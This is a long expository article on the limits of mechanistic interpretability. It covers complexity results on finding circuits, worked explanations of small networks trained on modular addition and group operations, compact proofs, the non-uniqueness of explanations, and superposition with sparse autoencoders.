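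Accepting a circuit that isn't the smallest often doesn't make the search easier. For the first five questions, Adolfi and colleagues ruled out polynomial-time methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the optimum, as well as methods that can get as close to it as the user likes by using more computation. They also ruled out three kinds of method that rely on chance or make occasional errors. Finding a sufficient circuit stays hard even if the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights, and even if the circuit itself is small.

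Some questions become easy with a small change. Checking whether an output survives deletions is fixed-parameter tractable if the set of candidate neurons is small, which is useful for studying self-repair. Finding neurons that respond to a concept only requires running the examples and comparing activations, much as Gurnee and colleagues did.

A circuit with at least one indispensable neuron, which Adolfi and colleagues call quasi-minimal, is also easy to find. Suppose the neurons are deleted one by one in a fixed order. The full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, so some single deletion must break the circuit. A computer can find such a deletion by repeatedly halving the range it has to search, which takes only about 21 tests for the 2.3 million neurons in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The circuit just before that deletion is sufficient and contains one neuron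 known to be necessary, but almost all the others may be superfluous.

The easy questions therefore pose only a cost problem, while the hard ones support the view that explanation is intractable. But even a computer that could answer all of them would only produce lists of neurons, and someone would still have to work out what each circuit computes. On the other hand, an explanation doesn't have to use the smallest possible circuit. A circuit of 150 neurons may be almost as useful as one of 140, and ruling out methods that get arbitrarily close to the minimum doesn't by itself rule out a method that always stays within, for example, twice the minimum.

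### Do worst cases resemble trained networks?

An NP-hardness result means that no fast method works for every network, including networks built to encode a logic puzzle, which training may never produce. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case analysis may not reflect how hard models are to interpret in practice. Computers also regularly solve large instances of other NP-complete problems. Chip designers, for example, rely on programs that solve the satisfiability problem, which is finding values that make a logical formula true. Adolfi and colleagues point out that these programs might help to find sufficient circuits for known inputs, because a computer can efficiently translate that problem into a satisfiability problem. The version for every possible input has no such efficient translation, unless a widely held assumption about the complexity classes is false.

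Known structure can also make a hard question easy. Simas (2026) proves in *Less Is Harder Than More* that checking whether a system can do without one of its inputs is coNP-complete in general, but answers the question for a decision-tree classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier divides each image into 16 blocks with four possible values each, which allows about 4.3 billion images. On 510 test images, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction, but 15 were necessary for all possible images. A computer could establish the 15-block result by comparing the tree's branches, without going through all 4.3 billion images. A trained neural network doesn't come with such a tree, so someone would first have to find a comparable structure in it.

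Trained networks may well have structure that makes the hard questions easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think the evidence so far is against it. Fast methods often find circuits that fail on new inputs or contain unnecessary neurons, and the results vary a lot between tasks and settings. One well-known fast method, published by Conmy and colleagues in 2023, removes components one at a time if doing so barely affects the output. Because it runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to find the smallest circuit in general, but it is well suited to finding a quasi-minimal one.

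Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy network to show that removing one component at a time can miss a smaller correct circuit. Three of the network's components compute x2, x1 and x1 again, and the output is 1 if an odd number of these values are 1. The two copies of x1 cancel out, so the output always equals x2. Removing any one component makes the output wrong for some inputs, so all three seem necessary, but removing both copies of x1 at once leaves a correct circuit with a single component.

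### Circuits that come with a proof

Hadad and colleagues also tested how far exact methods can go on trained networks. They used a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's outputs for a whole range of inputs. For each circuit, they took three images and every version of them in which each pixel changes by at most a small amount. The verifier had to prove that the circuit's output stays within a set distance of the full network's for all of these. The method starts with the full network and removes a component only if the proof still succeeds without it.

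They ran it on four small image networks and compared it with an ordinary method that tests only the three images themselves. Most of the components were filters, groups of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in an image.

| Network's task | Components | Time, ordinary method | Share of ordinary circuits accurate throughout the range | Time, method with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
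| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 0.01 seconds | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 0.3 seconds | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.1 seconds | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 0.2 seconds | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

All circuits from the method with proofs were accurate throughout the range, and on average they were only slightly larger than the ordinary ones. Most of the ordinary circuits stayed within the set distance on the three original images but exceeded it after tiny changes to those images. Agreement on a few examples is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is faithful.

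In some runs on the digit network, Hadad and colleagues proved that a circuit was the smallest possible. Trying all 2³⁴ groups of neurons, at one proof per second, would have taken more than 500 years. This supports the reply that a problem that is hard in the worst case can still have solvable instances.

But the guarantees cover only images that are almost identical to the originals. When the researchers allowed pixel changes of 0.05 instead of 0.01 for the digit network, the running time rose from 10 minutes to 28, and the average circuit grew from about 16 neurons to about 29 of the 34, which made it hardly simpler than the network.

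Larger networks require more tests, and each test may take longer. A single pass tests each component once, and the digit network needed about 18 seconds per test. At that rate, a pass over 2.3 million neurons would take about 16 months on one machine, which is a matter of expense. However, verification is itself NP-hard, so the time per test could grow exponentially. The photograph network already averaged about 41 seconds per filter, even though the researchers cut off the verifier's search after 45 seconds per proof. They acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, but expect verifiers to keep improving. No method today can give a guarantee about a large language model, and the problem may turn out to be intractable.

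### Most functions have no short description

Complexity theory measures the work of finding an explanation, but a simple counting argument proves that some functions have no short explanation.

A function that takes n yes-or-no inputs and returns yes or no has a truth table, which lists its output for every combination of inputs. The table is N = 2ⁿ bits long. The table of the two-neuron network, for instance, is 0110. There are 2ᴺ possible tables and therefore 2ᴺ such functions.

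A description at least c bits shorter than the table has at most N − c bits. The number of such descriptions, including the empty one, is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−c) = 2^(N−c+1) − 1.

Each description fits at most one function, so the share of functions with a description this short is less than 2^(N−c+1) / 2^N = 2^(1−c).

A function with 20 binary inputs and a one-bit output has a table of about a million bits. In any fixed language, whether English, mathematics or computer code, fewer than one in a million such functions have an exact description at least 21 bits shorter than the table. A short exact explanation of the others is impossible.

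The counting argument doesn't show that trained networks compute functions with no short description. The digit network of Hadad and colleagues has 10,479 parameters, which take up about 335,000 bits at 32 bits each. Even if each of its 784 pixels could only be black or white, its truth table would have about 10²³⁶ entries. The parameters are an extremely short description by comparison, so the network computes one of the rare functions that have a short description. The counting argument also doesn't show whether there is an even shorter description that a person could read.

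### How much error a shorter explanation must contain

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) applies algorithmic information theory to explanations of AI models. The theory measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model. The central theorem is that an explanation shorter than the model's shortest program by more than a fixed constant must give a different output from the model on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation would be a program for the model shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible. The explanation's largest error is therefore at least the smallest possible distance between a right output and a wrong one.

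The theorem rules out short explanations that are exact for every input, but not ones that are almost always right, such as a one-page explanation that fails on one input in a trillion. Rao also makes the stronger but false claim that, for almost any randomly chosen function of n bits, every explanation shorter than roughly 2ⁿ − n bits is wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. An explanation could store three quarters of the truth table and answer "no" for the rest, which would make it wrong for only about an eighth of all inputs. The proof does work for explanations shorter than about 18 percent of the table.

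A function's shortest program also may not explain it. Suppose a network learned Go only by playing against itself. A computer that always rounds the same way could rebuild the network exactly from the rules of Go, the training code and the random seed. These are much shorter than the list of the network's parameters, but they don't explain its moves. Failing to find a short description also doesn't prove that none exists, because no general method can calculate the length of a function's shortest program.

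Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, took the model's performance into account as well. They call an explanation completely faithful if a computer can use it to calculate the probabilities of the model's outputs to any desired precision. Apart from small terms, their inequality is:

length of a completely faithful explanation + average surprise at the correct outputs ≥ average complexity of the correct outputs

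Surprise is low when the model gives the correct outputs a high probability, and the complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input. As in file compression, someone who knows the model's probabilities can specify a likely output in a few bits. The explanation and these bits together form a program for the output, so their combined length can't be less than the output's complexity. If the correct outputs are complex and the model performs well, the explanation must be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the behaviour that matters for a given use.

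In practice, the inequality may require only a short explanation. A program can always contain the output word for word, so an output's complexity is never much greater than its length. If a chatbot's answers average 2,000 characters, or about a page, the inequality can't require an explanation much longer than that. For a yes-or-no decision on a loan, the required length is close to zero. The inequality can rule out only explanations shorter than this limit, so it doesn't show that a completely faithful explanation of a language model must be too long to read.

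### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and computer scientist who created Mathematica, has argued that trained neural networks may have no short explanation. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its result is to carry out every step. His standard example is Rule 30, which updates a row of cells that are each on or off. A cell is on in the next row if its left neighbour is on and both the cell and its right neighbour are off, or if its left neighbour is off and at least one of the other two is on. Starting from a single "on" cell, this rule produces a pattern that looks random. Wolfram believes there is no shortcut for predicting the pattern, but this is unproven, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling the question.

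In his 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning? Some Minimal Models*, Wolfram trained grids of similarly simple rules by making random changes and keeping those that didn't worsen performance. The grids learned tasks such as producing a pattern that dies out after a chosen number of steps, but he could find no recognisable design in how they did so. He compares training to building a wall from irregular stones, because it finds pieces of irreducible computation that happen to fit together. In general, there may therefore be no short explanation of how the trained system works.

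An irreducible process has no shortcut for predicting its results, but a short description can still explain its procedure. Rule 30 takes one sentence to state. Computers use a function called SHA-256 to check that nobody has altered a file. Its designers specified every step in a few pages, yet as far as anyone knows, the only way to find its output for a new file is to run it.

Wolfram's stronger claim is that trained systems don't have a short description of this kind either, because training selects pieces that work without giving each a purpose. If this is true of language models, no short narrative can explain a whole model. But his evidence comes from small systems that he built for illustration, and he hasn't proved that large networks share this property. Grokking, in which a network's internal complexity typically falls as it learns to handle new examples, suggests that training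 can also produce more orderly structure. Researchers have to examine a network's internals to find out which kind of structure it has.

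## Small networks that have been explained in full

Researchers have worked out the full procedure by which a few small networks turn input into output. Each network performs a single mathematical task. Because these networks were trained, unlike the hand-built two-neuron network, they are the best evidence that a trained network can be explained completely.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition starts again from zero when the total reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. Clock hours have a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add with a modulus of 113. The network was trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible input pairs. Going by its dimensions, it has about 227,000 parameters.

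The network soon got all its training examples right but did badly on other pairs. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100 percent, an example of grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds a and b:

1. It places each number on a circle. The coordinates of a are cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far around the circle each step of 1 goes.
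2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points with these trigonometric identities:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer c, the network computes a score:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total.

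A cosine is never greater than 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. In step 3 this happens only when c is the right answer.

Take a modulus of 7, a single frequency k = 1, and the sum 3 + 5. Step 1 turns 3 into the point (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 into (−0.22, −0.97). Step 2 combines them into (0.62, 0.78). This is the point for 8, and also the point for 1, because 8 is one full turn plus 1. Step 3 gives the scores cos(2π(8 − c)/7):

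| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The highest score is at c = 1, the right answer.

With a modulus of 113, any single frequency would give the right answer a score of 1 and some wrong answer a score of 0.998. The network therefore relies on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 14, the answer eight places away from the right one scores 0.998. But if all five frequencies count equally, that answer totals only about 1.4, while the right answer totals 5.

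### How the explanation was tested

Nanda and colleagues first checked the formula against the network's numbers and found that a weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the output scores. They then intervened on the network and measured its loss, which is lower when its predictions are closer to the right answers. The loss was about 0.00000024 before they intervened.

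| Intervention | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines | rises by 3% |
| Remove one of the five frequencies from the output scores | rises sharply |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the output scores | falls by 70% |
| Keep only the ten patterns of neuron activations that carry the sines and cosines | falls by 50% |
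| Remove those ten patterns and keep the rest | rises to 5.27 |

A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of about 4.7, so without the ten patterns the network did worse than guessing. Removing everything the explanation treats as irrelevant improved the network's performance. These results are strong evidence for the explanation, because a description that merely sounded plausible would have been unlikely to predict both.

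Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them, and found that the circular procedure formed gradually between rounds 1,400 and 9,400. Accuracy figures had not shown this, because accuracy on new pairs jumped only afterwards, while the network was losing what it had memorised.

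The explanation still left some details open. The simple formulas fit the other 79 neurons less well, and the explanation didn't fully specify how ReLU neurons multiply waves when they only add their inputs and set negative sums to zero.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many networks to do addition modulo 59. They saw signs of the "clock" algorithm, their name for the procedure that Nanda and colleagues found, in a standard one-layer transformer. They also trained a version whose attention was fixed to give both inputs equal weight. This network also placed the numbers on circles and added correctly, but it used a different procedure, the "pizza" algorithm.

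The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. For all pairs with the same modular sum, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the direction of the line gives the answer. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. The score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the clock score. The first depends on how far apart the inputs are, because the midpoint of two distant points is close to the centre, where the slices are narrow. With a modulus of 7 and k = 1, three sums with the same answer show the difference:

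| Sum | Clock score of the right answer | Pizza score of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the output scores and the clock formula for about 75 percent. Someone who knew only the clock algorithm might have taken 75 percent as rough confirmation that the network used it. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the network, its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The complete network avoids these errors by combining several circles.

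The two networks probably differ because the clock algorithm requires multiplication, which attention makes possible, whereas the pizza algorithm requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily produce. When Zhong and colleagues strengthened the attention step by step, the learned algorithm changed sharply from pizza to clock, and in wider networks this happened at a higher attention strength.

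Most of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on clean circles, and the share was 12 percent or less among those with two to four layers. The others also reached perfect accuracy on new pairs, but their numbers lay on lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks for future study. The clock explanation is well supported for the network that Nanda and colleagues examined, but it doesn't explain every network that learns the same task.

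### Two explanations of the same network

Researchers have also disagreed about a single type of network, whose task was to combine reorderings of five objects. Given two of the 120 possible reorderings, the network had to output the one that results from carrying out both in succession. Mathematicians call a system of this kind a group, and modular addition is another example.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the explanation of modular addition to groups, such as the reorderings of a set of objects. Each reordering can be written as a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. They proposed that the network multiplies these matrices and selects the answer that matches. Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), proposed instead that neurons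 sort reorderings into classes, such as all those that move the first object to third place, and test whether the result belongs to a given class. They found that the mixture of classes varied between networks that differed only in their random starting values.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) concluded that both accounts describe real properties of the neurons, but that neither explains how the neurons together produce the answer. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain what the ReLU step does. The account based on classes would fit many parameter settings, including some that would make a network perform badly.

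Wu and colleagues found a structure that both groups had missed. The network's parameters store a small set of arrows, and each matrix reorders them, much as turning a tetrahedron can swap its corners. This structure accounts for both the matrices and the classes. It also explains why networks learn one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another, a question the first study had left open. The more common kind needs only five arrows and therefore at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten arrows and at least 100 neurons.

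The dispute also showed a weakness in how researchers test explanations. Stander and colleagues had supported their account with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network that they knew could not work in the proposed way, and the results still seemed to support the account. In this case, a successful intervention was therefore only weak evidence for the explanation, though a failed one could have refuted it.

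A finished explanation therefore deserves confidence only for the network the researchers studied, and only to the extent that their tests could have revealed a competing explanation. Even a correct explanation may lack detail. Wu and colleagues report that Yip and others showed in 2024 how ReLU neurons perform the multiplication in modular addition. Together, the neurons approximate an integral, the area under a curve, by adding up many thin slices.

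### Explanations as proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed a more demanding test, in which an explanation has to make it easier to prove something about the network. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Their explanation is that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it and copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates.

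A proof that a network is accurate consists of a mathematical argument and the record of a program's run. The program reads the network's parameters and calculates a percentage, and the argument guarantees that this percentage is never higher than the network's true accuracy, even if the explanation of the network is wrong. The proof's length is roughly the number of operations in the run. Trying all 16.8 million possible inputs gives the exact accuracy, but someone who understands the network should be able to use a shorter proof.

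| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | no explanation | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | the network's division into separate paths, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | the whole explanation | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof checks only inputs that contain at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on the relevant inputs of this kind, it is also right on the others. The length of this proof grows with the cube of the size of the number range, which is 64 here. The sub-cubic proof grows more slowly.

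The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. To make the proof another 16 times shorter, Gross and colleagues had to accept a guarantee about 25 points lower, although the networks were as accurate as before. The guarantee drops because a proof must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. For example, one important table of numbers in the network is the product of four others, and all five are close to very simple patterns. But replacing each of the four with its simple pattern, and assuming that the small errors combine in the worst possible way, gives an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which makes the guarantee worthless.

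Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. They suspect that in many networks there is no short, readable reason why the small errors don't add up. If that is true of large models, a concise explanation could correctly describe what a model does and still not support a proof. They suggest that researchers might settle for guarantees about typical cases, which would be easier to obtain but weaker.

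Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on reorderings. Their explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of them, in about a third of the time brute force needed. The explanation based on classes guaranteed nothing for any of the 100, and the new one guaranteed nothing for about half. When Wu and colleagues examined this half, they found that many of the networks did not work as their explanation described, so the method had exposed gaps in it. But a worthless guarantee doesn't prove an explanation wrong, because the program may have overestimated the error that could come from what the explanation leaves out.

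Unlike the later proofs by Hadad and colleagues, these guarantees cover every possible input, but only for networks with a single layer.

### From arithmetic to language

The small cases show that some trained networks can be explained, but they are much weaker evidence that explanation remains practical as networks grow. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 300,000 times the size of the modular addition network, which solves one task with one procedure and can be run on every input. Researchers could also state the addition task exactly and knew the relevant mathematics before they started, whereas nobody has a comparable description of what a language model does. Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models would need automated methods.

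How hard a network looks to interpret can depend on the mathematics used to analyze it. Several researchers had studied networks that do modular multiplication instead of modular addition. The parameters seemed to contain waves of every frequency, which suggested a more complicated procedure. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this impression came from using a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the equivalent tool for multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and the procedure turns out to be a form of addition.

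Modular multiplication can be done by adding exponents, as on a slide rule. With a modulus of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 3⁰ = 1, 3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4 and 3⁵ = 5. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore means adding their exponents, 2 and 3. The result is 3⁵, or 5, which is the remainder of 12 divided by 7. A network that has learned these exponents can add them on a circle.

No amount of extra computing with the first tool would have revealed this. It required a different method, which mathematicians happened to have developed already. There may be no comparable mathematics for language. One alternative is to train language models with sparse weights, most of which are zero, so that their circuits are easier to isolate.

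### Many explanations for one network

The disputes about addition and reorderings ended when someone found a better explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standard tests always leave only one explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions determine it uniquely, and Méloux and colleagues applied this idea to explanations. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned the same task as the two-neuron network.

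They tested two ways of looking for an explanation. In the first, a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interprets its neurons. In the second, a researcher starts with a possible algorithm and looks for its variables inside the network. A variable passes if swapping the corresponding activations between two inputs always changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Neither approach gave a unique explanation:

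- Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error.
- A single circuit had several valid interpretations.
- More than one algorithm passed the swapping test perfectly.
- A single algorithm could pass the test in different parts of the network.

The two-neuron network shows that more than one interpretation can fit the same network. On the four possible inputs, h1 takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. We could read it as "at least one input is on", counting 1 and 2 as yes, or as "exactly one input is on", counting only 1 as yes. Both readings fit every activation, and the rule "h1 and not h2" gives the right output under either. Forcing h2 to zero for the input (1, 1) distinguishes them, because the output becomes 2 and only the first reading implies a nonzero output. The third result on the list is therefore more troubling than the second, since its algorithms had already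 survived interventions.

Ambiguity is more likely when a task has few inputs, because four cases can't rule out many explanations. A larger task would rule out more, but a larger network also allows many more, and nobody can test them all. Researchers who start from possible algorithms usually test a few they thought of themselves, and Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose them. A perfect result therefore doesn't show that an untested algorithm would have done worse. Learned features are unstable in a similar way, since retraining a sparse autoencoder can produce different ones.

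### When the map does the work

To test whether an algorithm describes a network, researchers need a map, which is a rule that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Most use linear maps, which can only form weighted sums of activations. Causal abstraction, the theory behind the test, doesn't require the map to be linear. It counts an algorithm as a description of the network if interventions on both have matching effects under the map.

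In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the maps between them are unrestricted. Their main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that changing a layer's activations can produce every possible output. The first assumption means that each layer's activations still contain the whole input, so a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input and carry out the algorithm itself. The match may therefore reveal nothing about what the network does.

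They also showed the problem in practice with sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", which a capable model completes with "Ann". They used nonlinear maps to match an algorithm for this task to language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing, and the swapping test gave the right result 100 percent of the time. They also found a match for trained models that were too small to do the task.

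The proof fails if only linear maps are allowed, but this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always do so. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss part of a real algorithm, but if they allow every map, they may find algorithms that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. They did find that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as the models were trained. Researchers could therefore use an untrained network as a control and count a match only if it needs a much simpler map than the control does.

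### Choosing between explanations

Méloux and colleagues discuss three responses to ambiguity: accepting every explanation that lets people predict and control the network, adopting stricter criteria, and requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. Scientists already accept multiple explanations of the same thing when these serve different purposes or differ in their level of detail. But the experiments kept the purpose and level of detail the same, so the competing explanations contradicted each other about what happened inside the network.

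This may not matter to an engineer who only wants to correct one kind of error, but it matters to someone who wants assurance about how the network will behave in new situations, where the explanations may disagree.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on the philosophy of science for ways to choose between explanations. They recommend explanations that are simple, connect many observations, and are hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve the balance between fit and complexity. They consider compact proofs promising because these take several of these qualities into account. If a proof relied on an extremely complicated map, it would also be long, and its length would count against the explanation. Their endorsement isn't entirely independent, since Jaburi also worked on the study of reorderings.

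These criteria can rule out some explanations, but people still have to decide how to apply them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that produces it. They point out that these measures can rank the same explanations differently. More computing power would not settle which measure to use. Méloux and colleagues already had enough to check every candidate in their tiny networks, and they found so many explanations because their search was exhaustive.

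## Whether neurons and learned features have definite meanings

People who think opacity is only a cost problem assume that each unit of a network, or some recoverable combination of units, has a meaning that a person can state. The simplest way to test this is to try to write down what each neuron in a language model responds to.

### Labelling every neuron

GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons in its MLP layers, too many for people to examine by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore used a newer model, GPT-4, to label all of them. The Decoder describes three steps, which a computer repeats for each neuron:

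1. GPT-4 reads passages of text marked with the neuron's activations and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. Given only this description, GPT-4 predicts how strongly the neuron would activate at each token of a text.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations and calculates a score. A perfect match scores 1.

In its announcement, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

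A low score can mean that the labeller is too weak or that the neuron has no short description. A better model would fix only the first problem. There was some evidence of weak labelling, since scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and people still wrote better ones than GPT-4. But OpenAI acknowledged that some neurons might be impossible to describe briefly, or might represent concepts that people have no words for.

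Even a high score covers only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the model's output. A neuron that is active on full stops might make a capital letter more likely, or it might help the model count sentences. Later in 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues tested the highest-scoring descriptions and found many errors and little evidence that the neurons influenced the output as the descriptions implied.

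*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives an example of a neuron with no simple description. The neuron, in a small language model, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A label listing all four kinds of text wouldn't tell anyone which one was present when the neuron was active.

### Three features in two neurons

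The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the crowding of many features into fewer neurons. Suppose that a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in two neurons, whose activations may be negative as well as positive. It can give each feature its own direction, with 120 degrees between them:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number is neuron 1's activation, and the second is neuron 2's. If several features are active, their activations add up. A feature's reading is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the feature's corresponding coordinate, with a negative total replaced by zero. When only A is active, the reading for A is 1·1 + 0·0 = 1, and the reading for B is 1·(−0.5) + 0·0.87 = −0.5, which becomes 0.

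| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three features and neuron 2 to two of them. A single active feature is recovered exactly, but two active features are recovered at half strength, and three cancel out.

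These errors matter little if features are rarely active together. If each feature is active one percent of the time, independently of the others, then when any feature is active, two or more are active only about one percent of the time. The interference is also much weaker in large networks, because two random directions in a space with 10,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular. A feature in such a space typically adds only about one percent of its strength to another feature's reading.

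Labelling neurons one by one fails in this network, however much anyone spends on it. A perfect label for neuron 1 would be "rises with A and falls with B and C". But an activation of −0.5 could come from either B or C, and only the activation of neuron 2 shows which. More labour would make the labels more precise but would not give either neuron a single meaning. The network's units with one meaning are directions, which an investigator who sees only the activations has to find first.

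Training networks with fewer active neurons doesn't stop neurons from having several meanings. Bricken and colleagues tried this and found that neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. In their example, a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and it reads four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own token. If the neuron responds to one kind, the model predicts that kind's token perfectly but otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the neuron with two meanings.

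### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. It has two parts. The encoder turns the model's activations x, a list of numbers, into feature activations, most of which should be zero:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of weights for feature i, bᵢ is its bias, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. The decoder then rebuilds x as a sum of the features' directions dᵢ, plus a constant c:

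x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The set of directions is called the dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the loss:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · (f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the real activations. The second is a penalty that grows with the total activation of the features, which pushes the SAE to use few of them for any one token. The researcher chooses λ, the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. Neither term measures whether the features have meaning, but researchers hope that the fewest directions that rebuild the activations will be ones people can understand.

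Recovering many sparse features exactly from fewer activations is NP-hard. Bricken and colleagues argue that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may still work, because the model surely doesn't solve an NP-hard problem each time it uses its own features. An SAE resembles one of the model's layers, so it should extract those features about as well as the model does.

### From one layer to Claude

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 features. One of these features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active.

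They also switched the feature off, which made Arabic characters less likely where they belonged, and forced it to a high value, which made the model write Arabic characters after a list of numbers. The SAE was trained only on the layer's activations, not on their effects on the output, so these results are good evidence that the model uses the feature. No single neuron matched the feature, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

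To see how much of the layer the dictionary captured, the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The model kept 79 percent of the improvement that the layer normally makes to its predictions. The largest dictionary kept 94.5 percent, but it has 256 features for every neuron in the layer.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. Its three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features and covered the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

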